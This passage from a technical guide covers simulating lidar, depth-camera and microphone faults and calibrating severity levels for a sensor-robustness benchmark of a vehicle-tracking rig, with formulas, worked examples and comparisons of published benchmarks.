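- **Kept**, with a lower reflectivity and with noise of standard deviation ΔR / √(2 · SNR) added to the distance. Here ΔR is the sensor's range accuracy, set to 9 cm, and SNR is a plain ratio. At the limit of detection the noise is about 6 cm.

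Kilic and colleagues drew a new rainfall rate for each scan from an exponential distribution. Random rates suit training data, but a benchmark should fix one rate per severity level.

They also compared LISA with the fog model from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, which they adapted to rain, and with a rain model by Goodin and colleagues. The scores are the mean average precision, in per cent, of three detectors trained on clear scans and tested on vehicles in the Waymo dataset.

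| Detector | Clear | Adapted fog model | Goodin and colleagues | LISA | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 50.8 | 10.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 58.8 | 11.9 | 31.8 | 48.5 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 57.4 | 11.7 | 35.4 | 42.2 |

The choice of simulator changes the score far more than the choice of detector. LISA is too harsh in all three rows, and the adapted fog model is too mild. LISA is clearly closer to real rain only for PV-RCNN, and even that evidence is weak because Kilic and colleagues had no public dataset with the same scene in real rain and in clear weather. LISA did better as training data, raising the real-rain scores of all three detectors by 2 to 6 points, while each of the other simulators made at least one detector worse.

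*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses cruder methods to simulate the effects of weather and motion on lidar: removing points, stretching the point cloud unevenly, deforming parts of it and adding outliers. LISA's physics also produces missing points and outliers, but not stretching or deformation, because rain doesn't change the shape of a wall. The darkness test in *RoboDriveVLM* sensibly leaves the lidar data unchanged.

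Haze from rain has little effect over the courtyard's short distances, so nearby drops are the main concern there. LISA needs one change to simulate these drops for a continuous-wave time-of-flight camera. It keeps only the strongest echo, but such a camera would mix the drop's echo with the vehicle's, just as it mixes echoes from the near and far surfaces at an edge.

### Robust-Ego3D

Robust-Ego3D, presented in *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is probably the most detailed treatment of depth faults in an RGB-D (colour and depth) benchmark. It tests programs that estimate a camera's path and build a 3D model of the surroundings. Xu and colleagues rendered colour and depth video from 3D scans of eight indoor scenes, which avoids the faults already present in recorded video. The benchmark has 1,000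 sequences and 124 corrupted settings, only four of which concern the depth image.

A comparison of datasets motivated those four faults. In TUM-RGBD, recorded with a real sensor, 25 per cent of the depth values are missing, compared with 0.39 per cent in the rendered Replica data. The toolbox offers five severity levels for each fault, but the benchmark uses only the middle one.

| Depth fault | Level 1 | Level 3 (used) | Level 5 |
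|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, scale | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Edge erosion, rate | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Missing rectangular patches | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Usable range | 0.2–4.4 m | 0.4–4.0 m | 0.6–3.6 m |

Missing depth hardly affected most of the programs, because they ignore empty pixels. Noisy depth did more harm and affected all of them. Noise raised GO-SLAM's path error, averaged over 24 runs, from 0.46 to 3.78 cm, which made it worse than the version of GO-SLAM that uses no depth.

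That conclusion depends on how Xu and colleagues made the faults. Their noise is the same size at every distance, and they say they took its parameters from ImageNet-C, where noise applies to brightness. If the scale is in metres, the noise at level 3 is 90 times the illustrative stereo camera's error at 1 m and nearly 6 times its error at 4 m. The holes are mild for a tracker, because random patches that cover 20 per cent of the image usually leave most of a vehicle visible. A real sensor can get no readings from a dark, glossy vehicle while still getting them from the ground around it. The builder of the courtyard benchmark should therefore place holes according to reflectance and not expect them to be harmless.

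*SenseWeather* provides a clear and a degraded colour image for each view, but only one depth image. This is enough for its purpose, which is to repair colour images using other sensors. A test of fusion in rain would also need a degraded depth image.

### Depth estimated from colour images

Some systems have no depth sensor and use a neural network to estimate distance from a single colour image. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested 42 such models by applying 18 corruptions to the colour images and leaving the correct distances unchanged. Its outdoor set, KITTI-C, has 62,730 images at five severity levels. Its indoor set, NYUDepth2-C, has 39,240 images at four levels and omits fog, frost and snow.

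Their error measure combines the average relative error (Abs Rel) with δ₁, the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth:

DEE = (Abs Rel − δ₁ + 1) / 2

A model scores 0.10 if its relative error is 0.10 and 90 per cent of its pixels have depth estimates within the threshold factor of the true depth. The baseline model, MonoDepth2, scored 0.204 on blur and similar faults, 0.257 on weather and lighting, and 0.307 on noise and data processing.

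These figures measure a network's errors on corrupted images, not the failures of a depth camera. The two can fail in opposite conditions. Darkness removes the network's input but has little effect on a camera that supplies its own light. A black car in daylight may be easy for the network to detect but leave a hole in the camera's depth map. A benchmark that labels both kinds of failure "depth corruption" would mislead anyone choosing between the two systems.

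Stereo colour cameras compute depth from two ordinary images. If the base dataset includes both images, as GDTM's stereo recordings do, the builder should corrupt them, with independent noise in each, and rerun the stereo matching, which then produces the holes and distance errors. If a depth camera saves only its finished depth map, the builder has to use the five-step procedure.

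## Simulating faults in microphones

Sounds from different sources add up in the air, so adding a recording of rain to a recording of a vehicle produces something close to what a microphone would have picked up from both at once. This makes background sound easier to simulate than rain in an image. The harder decisions are how loud to make the background and what to do with the combined signal.

The order of operations again follows the signal chain: reverberation, background sound, wind, the microphone's own noise, clipping, compression and finally dropouts.

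### Adding noise at a chosen SNR

The level of a recording is the root mean square of its samples, which run from −1 to 1. If the wanted signal has level S and the noise has level N, then

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(S / N)

To reach a target SNR, the builder multiplies the noise by the gain

g = S / (N · 10^(SNR/20))

If the signal level is 0.1 and the noise level is 0.05, the gain for a target of 0 dB is 2, which makes the noise as loud as the signal. For 10 dB, the gain is 0.63. Maharana and colleagues write the same rule with power, which is the square of the level, and for power the exponent is SNR/10. It is easy to use that exponent with levels by mistake. For a 10 dB target, this gives a gain of 0.2, so a file named "10 dB" has an SNR of 20 dB.

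As with images, existing noise masks the mildest settings. If the base recording has an SNR of 20 dB, adding noise at a nominal 30 dB lowers the SNR only to 19.6 dB.

In open air, sound from a small source loses 6 dB with every doubling of distance, so a vehicle is 12 dB quieter at a node 4 m away than at one 1 m away. Setting each microphone separately to an SNR of 10 dB would make the background 12 dB weaker at the far node, although both nodes stand in the same small courtyard. For tracking, it is better to compute one gain that gives an SNR of 10 dB for a vehicle at, for example, 2 m, and use it for every microphone throughout the session. The SNR is then 16 dB at 1 m and 4 dB at 4 m.

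### Measuring the level over active sound

Suppose the vehicle drives for one second of a ten-second clip, at a level of 0.1, and is silent for the rest. Its average power over the clip is a tenth of its power while driving, so the level over the whole clip is only 0.032. Noise scaled to 0 dB gets the same level of 0.032, and the SNR while the vehicle drives is 10 dB. In general, if the sound is active for a fraction p of the clip, the nominal SNR is too low by

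10 · log₁₀(1 / p)

decibels, or 3 dB if half the clip is silent. Clips with short events therefore receive milder noise than clips with continuous sound, and a model can look robust to noise because its test clips contain long silences.

Maharana and colleagues average the signal power over the whole clip, so a single bark gets less noise than a running engine at the same severity level. Shah and colleagues also define SNR over the whole recording in *Speech Robust Bench*, but audiobook narrators seldom pause for long, so the resulting error is probably small.

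Measuring S only where the wanted sound is present fixes this. A common method is to split the recording into frames of about 20 ms and leave out those far quieter than the loudest. For the courtyard rig, the motion-capture data are a better guide because they show when the vehicle is moving.

The noise recording needs the same check, since a siren with pauses has bursts well above its average level. The noise can also be shorter than the speech, in which case Shah and colleagues repeat it. The clips in ESC-50, one of their noise collections, last 5 seconds, while the speech recordings from LibriSpeech average 7.4 seconds, so many test files must contain the start of the same noise twice. A noise recording at least as long as the speech avoids the repetition and the possible click at the join.

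### The microphone's own noise and wind

Every microphone hisses slightly because air molecules and electrons move at random. White noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, is a fair approximation. The level of the hiss doesn't depend on the scene, and the data sheet usually gives it as an SNR relative to a 94 dB tone. A microphone rated at 65 dB therefore hisses as loudly as a 29 dB sound. If the vehicle produces 55 dB at the microphone (an illustrative value), the SNR is 26 dB. White noise at an SNR of 0 dB may be a useful stress test, but it should not be labeled "microphone noise". The builder should add the hiss at its rated level, with a separate random draw for each microphone.

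Wind noise arises at the microphone, where turbulent air pushes on the membrane and housing. It is strongest at low frequencies, comes in gusts, and can differ between microphones a few centimetres apart. A builder can synthesise it by filtering white noise so that its strength falls with frequency, then multiplying it by a slowly varying gust curve. Recording with the actual rig on a windy day, with the vehicle switched off, is better because it captures how the housing shapes the noise. A wind recording from a sound library may instead contain the sound of wind in distant trees, which a microphone array can locate like any other sound.

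Overall SNR is a poor measure of how much wind masks a sound. Suppose 99 per cent of the wind's power lies below 300 Hz and all of the motor's sound lies above. At an overall SNR of 0 dB, the SNR in the motor's range is 20 dB, so this wind masks the motor less than white noise would at an overall SNR of 10 dB. The builder should state the SNR within the frequency range of the wanted sound.

### Reverberation

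Sound reaches a microphone directly and again after bouncing off walls and floor. A room's impulse response h is what the microphone records when someone makes a very short click in the room: the click, a few separate reflections, and a fading tail. Any other sound behaves like a long series of clicks of different strengths, each followed by its own reflections. Adding them all up is a convolution:

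y(t) = Σ h(k) · x(t − k), summed over all delays k

If the impulse response h is 1 at zero delay, 0.5 at 20 ms and zero elsewhere, the output is the original sound plus an echo with half the amplitude, which arrives 20 ms later because it has travelled about 7 m farther.

Shah and colleagues use both simulated and measured impulse responses. They define severity for the simulated rooms as the time reverberation takes to fade by 60 dB, which averages 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds at the four levels. They also test a plain echo with delays from 125 to 1,000 ms. The loss of quality, estimated with programs that predict listeners' ratings, is slightly lower at the longest delay than at the shortest, so a higher level does not mean a worse echo.

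Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should include reverberation. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) exclude mild reverberation as cosmetic in *Modality Fault Lines*, which tests models that answer questions from text, pictures and sound. In speech tests, however, all nine English models in Shah and colleagues' main comparison lost more accuracy to reverberation and echo than to recorded background noise, after adjustment for the predicted loss of quality. Kim (2025), in *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, adds that noise and reverberation together often do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

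In the courtyard, impulse responses from closed rooms would be wrong, because there is no ceiling and much of the sound escapes upwards. The builder can measure responses on site, but three details need care:

- The response changes as the vehicle moves, so one fixed response per node is not enough. The builder should measure several along the track and fade from one to the next.
- A measured response begins with the travel time of the direct sound. The base recording already contains this delay, so the builder has to cut it off, by the same method for all four microphones of an array.
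- The base recording also contains the courtyard's own reflections. Convolution adds a second set, which makes the method better suited to simulating a more reverberant site than to reproducing this one.

Convolution comes before adding noise, because a microphone's own hiss doesn't reverberate in the room. Convolution also changes the signal's level, so the builder should measure S after convolving.

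### Clipping

Audio clipping is the counterpart of sensor saturation in a camera. The amplifier or converter can't exceed a maximum value, so loud peaks come out flat, and the flattening adds overtones that were not in the scene. The limit applies to everything the microphone picks up, so the builder has to mix first and then clip:

y = max(−1, min(1, G · (s + g · n)))

Here s is the wanted signal, n is all the added noise, and G is the recorder's gain. If the vehicle peaks at 0.7 and a siren at 0.6, their sum reaches 1.3 and clips where the peaks coincide, but clipping the two recordings separately would change neither.

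Many audio programs avoid clipping by dividing the mixture by its peak, here 1.3, so that it just fits. This leaves the SNR unchanged but removes the fault under test, so the file named "severe clipping" contains no clipping. It also lowers the vehicle's sound by 2.3 dB. If the program rescales only the node nearest the siren, the vehicle seems 1.3 times farther from that node, which could mislead a tracker that compares levels. The builder should keep the mixture in floating point until the clipping step. For a noise test without clipping, scaling all files, including the clean ones, by the same fixed factor provides the necessary headroom.

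Published clipping settings differ widely. Shah and colleagues multiply the signal by 10 to 40. They call this a change of gain, but the predicted loss of quality rises steeply with the factor, which suggests that the output clips. For noise-like sound at a level of 0.1, a gain of 10 would clip about a third of the samples and a gain of 40 about 80 per cent. Kang and colleagues lower the clipping threshold from 0.9 to 0.3. If these are fractions of the maximum value, even the lowest threshold clips only 0.3 per cent of samples in the same sound, which may be why their distortion test hardly affected most models. Defining severity by the share of clipped samples would make results comparable.

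### Dropouts and compression

Sound goes missing when a network loses packets, a buffer overflows or a plug is loose. The simplest simulation sets stretches of the recording to zero. The length of the gaps matters as much as their total duration. Muting 30 per cent of a ten-second clip can mean one gap of 3 seconds, during which a vehicle at 1 m/s travels 3 m, or 150 gaps of 20 ms, during each of which it travels 2 cm. Software can easily detect runs of exact zeros, but some receivers fill short gaps by repeating the last packet, so the benchmark should copy what the site's equipment does.

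Kang and colleagues distinguish muting a segment from cutting it out. Cutting shortens the clip, so all later sound arrives early relative to the video, which on the rig would be a clock fault. Muting 70 per cent of the sound lowered the accuracy of 14 models by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and cutting out 70 per cent lowered it by 7.2. Both figures probably understate the harm, because annotators had already rejected about half of these clips as uninterpretable.

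Lossy compression discards the parts of a sound that people are least likely to notice, but a model may need those parts. The most reliable way to simulate it is to encode the finished mixture with the site's own codec at a stated bitrate, decode it, and remove any added delay. Maharana and colleagues instead split the sound into blocks of 1,024 samples, convert each block to frequency components, and round these to a set number of steps, from 2²⁴ at the mildest level to 4 at the harshest. The two mildest levels probably leave the sound practically unchanged, and the harshest is much cruder than an ordinary codec.

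### Recorded and synthetic noise in published benchmarks

The same level number can stand for quite different faults.

| Fault | Shah and colleagues, levels 1–4 | Maharana and colleagues, levels 1–5 | Kang and colleagues, levels 10, 30, 50, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added sound | 30, 20, 10, 0 dB | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 dB | Not tested |
| Clipping | Gain of 10, 20, 30, 40 | Not tested | Threshold of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 |
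| Silence | Not tested | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% | 10, 30, 50, 70% |

Shah and colleagues' main text gives 10 to 40 dB for recorded noise, but their table of settings gives 0 to 30 dB, so anyone who wants to match their levels should check the code. In *RobustA*, the level is the share of test videos with corrupted sound, not the strength of the corruption. When all the test videos had corrupted sound, the baseline model scored between 63 and 68 per cent depending on the fault, which was worse than the 69 per cent it scored when the researchers removed the sound.

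Different types of noise at the same SNR can also do different amounts of harm. By the ratings that Shah and colleagues use, white noise at 30 dB reduces speech quality about as much as other people's voices at 10 dB. The type of noise can also change which model scores better. On a scale of added errors where lower is better, Nvidia's speech recogniser Parakeet RNN-T scored 1.6 on white noise and 4.2 on recorded noise. The medium-sized version of OpenAI's Whisper scored 3.3 and 2.8. A team that tested only white noise would choose Parakeet, which might be the worse choice for street noise.

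White noise is steady, so a model can learn or estimate it and compensate for it. Recorded rain, by contrast, contains separate impacts on hard surfaces. Crowd noise rises and falls, leaves short gaps in which the target sound is audible, and contains voices that a speech recogniser may transcribe. Kim notes that music often does more harm than white noise because its pitch and loudness keep changing.

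Recordings have drawbacks too. They contain the original microphone's hiss and the acoustics of the place where they were made, and rain on a tent sounds different from rain on paving. Variety is often limited. Maharana and colleagues use eight rain recordings for more than 14,000 clips from VGGSound, so their result for rain depends heavily on those eight. Mixing in a recording of drizzle at a lower SNR makes the drizzle louder, but it doesn't reproduce the different sound of heavier rain. For the courtyard, the best source is recordings made with the rig itself during real showers of measured intensity, while the vehicle is stationary. White noise remains useful as a control that any laboratory can reproduce exactly.

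### When an added sound changes the correct answer

Adding noise to a clip doesn't change the correct position label, but it may make a label that names a sound incomplete. Maharana and colleagues, for example, add sirens and smoke alarms to clips from AudioSet, whose 527 classes include sirens. If a clip labelled "dog" now contains a siren as loud as the dog, a model that reports a siren is correct but loses points. Added noise can also make a clip easier to classify, as when rain is added to a clip labelled "rain".

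Speech has a related problem. At Shah and colleagues' highest level, a second voice is as loud as the first, but the correct transcript contains only one of them. Unless something else identifies the wanted speaker, part of the measured error comes from the task's ambiguity. In the courtyard, the sound of a second vehicle would have the same effect on a tracker designed to follow only one, so background sound there should consist of rain, voices and distant traffic, with no small electric motors.

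The first safeguard is to compare the list of added sounds with the list of labels, and either drop the overlaps or add the new sound to the label. The second is a listening test like the one Kang and colleagues ran, in which annotators answered each question from the corrupted clip before seeing the official answer, then judged whether the official answer was still defensible. Under the most damaging audio faults, it was defensible for 95 per cent of the clips they checked, compared with 99 per cent for clean clips. Those faults mostly removed sound. Added sirens and voices can suggest a different answer, so the share could well be lower, and a builder who uses them should repeat the test.

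## Setting severity levels

A severity level's number has no meaning of its own. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, visibly lost accuracy starting at level 3 for ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but only at level 4 for its shot noise. The study left out level 5 because the damage often hid the object. A benchmark builder can tie levels to something more definite in five ways, and each makes a different comparison fair.

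| Basis of the level | What it makes comparable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical units | The same condition in different benchmarks, or in a benchmark and a weather record | A physical model and often a depth map. Difficulty still varies with the scene |
| Equal image similarity | The amount of visible change across image faults | Little computing, but the measure may ignore what a model needs |
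| Human perception | Strength as people see it, or whether people can still do the task | Annotators, and a new study for each fault and sensor |
| Equal loss in a reference model | Harm to one task, across faults and sensors | Many test runs, and levels that depend on the chosen model |
| Search for the failure point | The limits of different systems on one scale | Several runs per system and fault, with little information about mild damage |

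### Physical units

Hefny and colleagues used physical units in *SLAM Adversarial Lab* wherever they could, and related their rain and fog values to the categories that weather services use.

| Fault | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm/h) | 3 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Fog at night, visibility (m) | 200 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Video bitrate (Mbit/s) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dropped frames (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
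| Spots of dirt on the lens | 15 | 40 | 80 | 150 |

An engineer can compare the first four rows with rain gauge readings, weather reports or network logs. The dirt row is less useful because it gives the number of spots without their size or opacity.

The same physical conditions can still be harder in one scene than in another, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. At the severe level, light from an object 10 m away keeps 2 per cent of its strength, while light from one 3 m away, a typical distance in the courtyard, keeps 31 per cent.

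Combined faults also need to be checked for realism. In the tests of rain with motion blur, the car's speed rises from 30 to 120 km/h as the rain rises from 3 to 200 mm/h. Most drivers would slow down in rain that heavy, so the severe level is a stress test of an unlikely combination.

### Image similarity

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. Besides a term for average brightness, it contains the factor

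(2σ_xy + c) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c)

where σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the clean and the degraded patch, σ_xy is their covariance, and c is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

For *RobustSpring*, Oei and colleagues adjusted most corruptions to an SSIM of about 0.7. They used 0.2 for the four kinds of noise because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur, and they wanted the corruptions to look about equally strong.

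The formula explains the difference. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115, which lowers the factor to 0.11 on a plain wall whose pixel values vary by 0.02, but only to 0.86 on foliage that varies by 0.2. A blur that halves the contrast leaves the factor at 0.8 or more on both surfaces. The courtyard is mostly paving and walls, so its SSIM would fall to 0.2 with weaker noise than a leafy street's would. Equal SSIM in two datasets can therefore mean different sensor conditions.

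A different similarity measure would give different severity levels. The brightness corruption in *RobustSpring* adds 0.39 to every pixel value, over three times the typical change from the noise, yet its SSIM is 0.7.

Corruptions with equal SSIM also differed in difficulty. The benchmark tests optical flow models by measuring how far their predictions shift, in pixels, between the clean and the corrupted video. Defocus and rain both have an SSIM of 0.70, but SEA-RAFT's predictions shifted by 0.20 pixels under defocus and 16.73 under rain. Which corruption is worse also depends on the model. SPyNet's predictions shifted by 8.23 pixels under low contrast and 2.22 under Gaussian noise, while MS-RAFT+'s shifted by 0.87 under low contrast and 5.70 under noise.

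*RobustSpring* has only one severity level per corruption. A scene-flow model, which estimates motion in three dimensions, produces 2.1 TB of raw output on the 20 corruptions, and more levels would multiply that. However, a single level can't show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly as severity increases.

### Human perception

Oei and colleagues tested their thresholds with human participants, who saw a clean image beside three degraded versions and picked the one that looked reasonably corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still close to the original. The degraded versions had SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and the test covered five corruptions, one from each family. In 14 sessions of ten choices each, participants picked the benchmark's setting 87 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

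That is decent evidence that the chosen strengths are moderate. The alternatives were too widely spaced, though, to distinguish 0.7 from 0.6. Participants also never compared fog with blur, so the study is weak evidence that the two are equally strong.

Severity levels can also be based on the point at which people can no longer do the task. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its levels from a standard for surveillance cameras. The standard requires at least 25 pixels per metre to detect a person, 62.5 to observe what the person is doing, 125 to recognise someone familiar and 250 to identify a stranger. *SynDORBench* uses the midpoints between these limits, which correspond to distances of 23, 10.8 and 5.4 m for its simulated camera. It asks models whether a person is visible in the image and treats accuracy below 80 per cent as too low for practical use.

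Darkness can hide a person at any of these distances. Annotators therefore judged a sample of 2,000 images, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the remaining night images. This makes the labels fairer, but the mix of correct answers then varies between levels. The accuracy of the smallest model, SmolVLM2-256M, rose from 10 per cent at 5.4 m to 23 per cent at 23 m, probably because it answered "no" to almost everything and "no" was correct more often in distant images. A benchmark that changes its labels with severity should report how often each answer is correct at each level.

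### Searching for the failure point

The bisection search in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, which placed ORB-SLAM3's failure between 21 and 24 m of visibility, took eight trials. Hefny and colleagues gave it a range of 10 to 200 m, an error limit of 1.5 m and a tolerance of 5 m. After the two ends of the range, it tests one midpoint after another, and rounding each down to a whole metre reproduces the published result:

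10 (fail), 200 (pass), 105 (pass), 57 (pass), 33 (pass), 21 (fail), 27 (pass), 24 (pass)

The remaining interval is narrower than 5 m, so the search stops. A sweep through the range in small steps would have needed 37 trials and 4.6 times the running time. In general, a search takes

2 + log₂(range / tolerance)

trials, with the logarithm rounded up. A second search found that another program, Photo-SLAM, failed when between 45 and 47 per cent of frames were missing. It took 6 trials, against 14 for a sweep.

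A fixed tolerance in metres works poorly for fog because 5 m is only 2.5 per cent of a 200 m visibility but half of a 10 m visibility. Searching by ratio works better, and seven trials are enough to find the failure point to within 10 per cent anywhere between 10 and 200 m.

A fixed error limit leaves less room for programs that start with a larger error. On the clean driving video, ORB-SLAM3 had an error of 0.13 m with two cameras, and S3PO-GS had an error of 1.10 m with one. Under a 1.5 m limit, S3PO-GS's error can grow by only 0.4 m, compared with about 1.4 m for ORB-SLAM3. That limit is fair if the robot needs 1.5 m accuracy to stay on the road. For comparing how sensitive the programs are to fog, a multiple of each program's clean error is a better limit.

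Every system fails at a different point, so the builder has to generate new files for each system, and two systems may never run on the same corrupted video. Comparing systems directly still requires fixed levels.

### Steps that are too close together

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models that turn several camera views into a map of the surroundings. Its darkness corruption multiplies pixel values by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3 at its three levels. A white pixel drops from 255 to 217 at level 1, 83 at level 2 and 77 at level 3, so the last two levels are practically the same condition. Equal ratios between the levels would put the middle factor at about 0.50.

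Levels 2 and 3 are effectively equally dark, so an average over the three levels gives two thirds of the weight to one degree of darkness. A graph of the results would also flatten between levels 2 and 3, which a reader might mistake for robustness. The fog settings of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 have a milder form of the same problem, because the last two are close together.

Zhuo and colleagues say they chose the levels to avoid excessive losses, but LSS, one of the models without their repair method, lost 75 per cent of its clean score in the dark, averaged over the three levels. Even if it scored zero at the other two levels, it must have lost at least 26 per cent at level 1. That is a surprisingly large loss for an image only 15 per cent darker, and a good reason to inspect the files before reusing the scale.

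*AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in aerial rescue images, checks its severity levels by measuring an image statistic for each corruption on the same 20 images. The statistic must move steadily in one direction from level 1 to level 3. RESBev's darkness scale would pass this check because 0.3 is darker than 0.325, even though the difference is small, so the builder should also require a minimum step between levels.

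Image size can also shift the levels. *AegisBench* scales blur lengths and similar settings with the longer side of the image, so a level stays constant relative to the frame, but the same blur obscures a person only 20 pixels tall more than a larger one.

### When a higher level is not harder

A model's results may not get steadily worse even when severity levels are well spaced. SLAM programs follow small distinctive details, called features, from frame to frame. Hefny and colleagues measured how many frames a feature lasted on average with ORB, a hand-designed method, and with SuperPoint, a trained network.

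| Video and fault | Method | Clean | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, rain | ORB | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.1 | Failed |
| Driving, rain | SuperPoint | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Indoors, dirt on the lens | ORB | 106 | 113 | 120 | 122 | 121 |
| Indoors, dirt on the lens | SuperPoint | 53 | 66 | 111 | 87 | 59 |
| Indoor flight, low bitrate | ORB | 20.7 | 17.6 | 15.7 | 18.9 | Failed |

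Dirt on the lens made ORB's tracks longer, but the average number of matched features fell from 207 to 115. Track length alone would therefore make the dirty lens look like an improvement. Hefny and colleagues suggest that the dirt happened to cover parts of the image with weaker features, so the durable ones that remained would have raised the average track length.

ORB's rain results at the first three severity levels give no sign of the failure at the fourth, which could begin anywhere between 50 and 200 mm/h.

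*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger corruption did more damage to answers that had been correct on clean images, but also pushed some wrong answers towards the correct one. The paper interprets the shift towards correct answers as instability rather than genuine correction. If a model loses 20 correct answers and gains 10 by luck, its score falls by only 10, so the builder should count losses and gains separately.

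### Why noise has no common unit across sensors

Level 3 noise is measured in electrons or pixel values for the rig's camera, as an error in disparity or metres for the depth sensor, and as a sound level for the microphones. Expressing all three as signal-to-noise ratios hides this difference in units but doesn't make level 3 equally severe for each sensor.

For depth, the ratio of a distance to its error is almost meaningless. With 3 cm of noise, the ratio is 100 for a vehicle 3 m away and 200 at 6 m, yet the vehicle stands out no better from the ground at 6 m. The tracker needs the vehicle's height above the paving, perhaps 15 cm, and the noise is a fifth of that at both distances.

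The sensors also supply different amounts of data. If the vehicle covers 100 × 50 pixels, a model can average 5,000 noisy values, which reduces independent noise about seventyfold. Each microphone delivers 1,067 samples in the 67 ms between two frames, and the model has to find tiny time differences between the signals from four microphones. A signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB per pixel therefore provides a very different amount of evidence about the vehicle's position than 10 dB per sound sample.

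In *ADMN*, Wu and colleagues give each modality its own noise range. For GDTM, the standard deviation runs from 0 to 3 for colour images but only from 0 to 0.75 for depth images, because depth is more sensitive to noise in that dataset. They clip the noisy values to the range 0 to 1, so at the highest setting about 87 per cent of mid-grey colour pixels turn pure black or white.

For MM-Fi, a dataset of people performing everyday and exercise movements, the same researchers used noise levels of up to 2 for colour and up to 3 for depth. Colour images therefore get two thirds as much noise as depth images in MM-Fi, but four times as much in the other dataset. No single ratio of camera noise to depth noise suits both, evidently because it depends on the task, the scene and how the depth values are stored.

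### Equal loss in a reference model

What the three sensors do have in common is the task. The builder can train one tracker per sensor and raise each fault until its tracker has lost a given share of its clean score. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for questions about scientific images, defines that share as

loss = 1 − A_corrupted / A_clean

where A is the accuracy. ImageNet-C uses a reference model too, but only after the test. As *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) explains, equal level numbers differ in difficulty from one corruption to another, so researchers divide each error by that of a fixed baseline network. This adjusts the scores and leaves the images as they are.

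The formula requires a score that falls as the tracker gets worse, so position error can't be used directly because it rises. For the rig, the score can be the share of frames in which the estimated position is within 20 cm of the true position. All values in this table are illustrative.

| Reference tracker | Clean score | Setting | Level 1: 10% loss | Level 2: 25% loss | Level 3: 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
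| Colour camera only | 92% | Light relative to the clean recording, with brightness restored by gain | 1/10 | 1/40 | 1/150 |
| Depth camera only | 88% | Added disparity noise | 0.4 pixels | 1 pixel | 2.5 pixels |
| Microphones only | 60% | SNR with added rain sound, for a vehicle 2 m away | 12 dB | 5 dB | −2 dB |

To find these settings, the builder runs each tracker at about eight strengths and interpolates. Suppose the camera tracker scores 72 per cent at 1/32 of the light and 63 per cent at 1/64. A loss of 25 per cent means a score of 69, a third of the way between those two scores, so the setting is a third of a halving below 1/32, or about 1/40.

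Trackers with the same relative loss can still have different scores. At level 3, the camera tracker succeeds in 46 per cent of frames and the microphone tracker in 30 per cent. The method also assumes that guessing scores close to zero. When a task has two possible answers, guessing scores 50 per cent, so the builder should subtract the chance score from both accuracies before calculating the relative loss.

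The levels depend on the trackers used to set them. Suppose a second camera tracker, trained on noisy images, loses 10, 25 and 50 per cent at 1/30, 1/120 and 1/500 of the light (also illustrative). At level 2 in the table, it loses only about 13 per cent, so camera noise and rain sound at that level are no longer equally harmful. If the builder had used this tracker as the reference, the camera levels would be about three times darker, and every fusion model in the test would appear more vulnerable to camera faults.

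Published results show that differences of this size are realistic. In the darkness tests of Zhuo and colleagues, LSS lost 75 per cent of its score and BEVFormer lost 40 per cent. In *COD10K-C* (2026), which tests the detection of camouflaged objects, the scores of two models, PFNet and ZoomNet, dropped sharply between levels 3 and 4 of the blur corruptions. If either model were the reference, the levels set for moderate and severe loss might both fall between those two blur levels, and a model that degrades more gradually would score almost the same at both.

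Taking the median setting across several reference trackers with different designs makes the severity levels depend less on any one tracker. None of these trackers should be a candidate in the test, because a candidate's losses at each level would be fixed in advance. The calibration recordings should also be separate from the test recordings. The settings should stay fixed even when better trackers appear, or results from different years will not be comparable.

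Physical units are still needed as a check, because a search for a 50 per cent loss can settle on conditions that never occur in nature. Under the rain formula of Tremblay and colleagues, rain would have to fall at about 9,000 mm/h to halve an object's contrast at 5 m through haze alone. If no plausible setting reaches the target loss, the builder should leave that level empty and report that the sensor withstands the fault.

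## Keeping a corruption consistent over time

A severity level sets how strong a corruption is in each frame. For video, the builder also has to decide how the corruption changes from one frame to the next. A tracker combines information from many frames, so the wrong kind of change can distort its score even if every frame looks realistic.

### Five kinds of change

| Change over time | Effects | How the program draws it |
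|---|---|---|
| New in every frame | Photon noise, read noise, row noise | Separately for each frame |
| Fixed | Fixed-pattern noise, dirt or cracks on the lens | Once per camera or recording |
| Slow drift | Exposure, fog density | As one series for the whole recording |
| Movement along paths | Rain, snow | As particles that the program carries from frame to frame |
| Bursts | Dropped frames, missing sound | As one series of working and failed states |

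Similar-looking faults can belong in different rows. Becker and colleagues note that defocus, motion blur and smoothing by the camera's software behave differently over time. A knocked lens blurs the image until someone refocuses it, while motion blur comes and goes with the motion.

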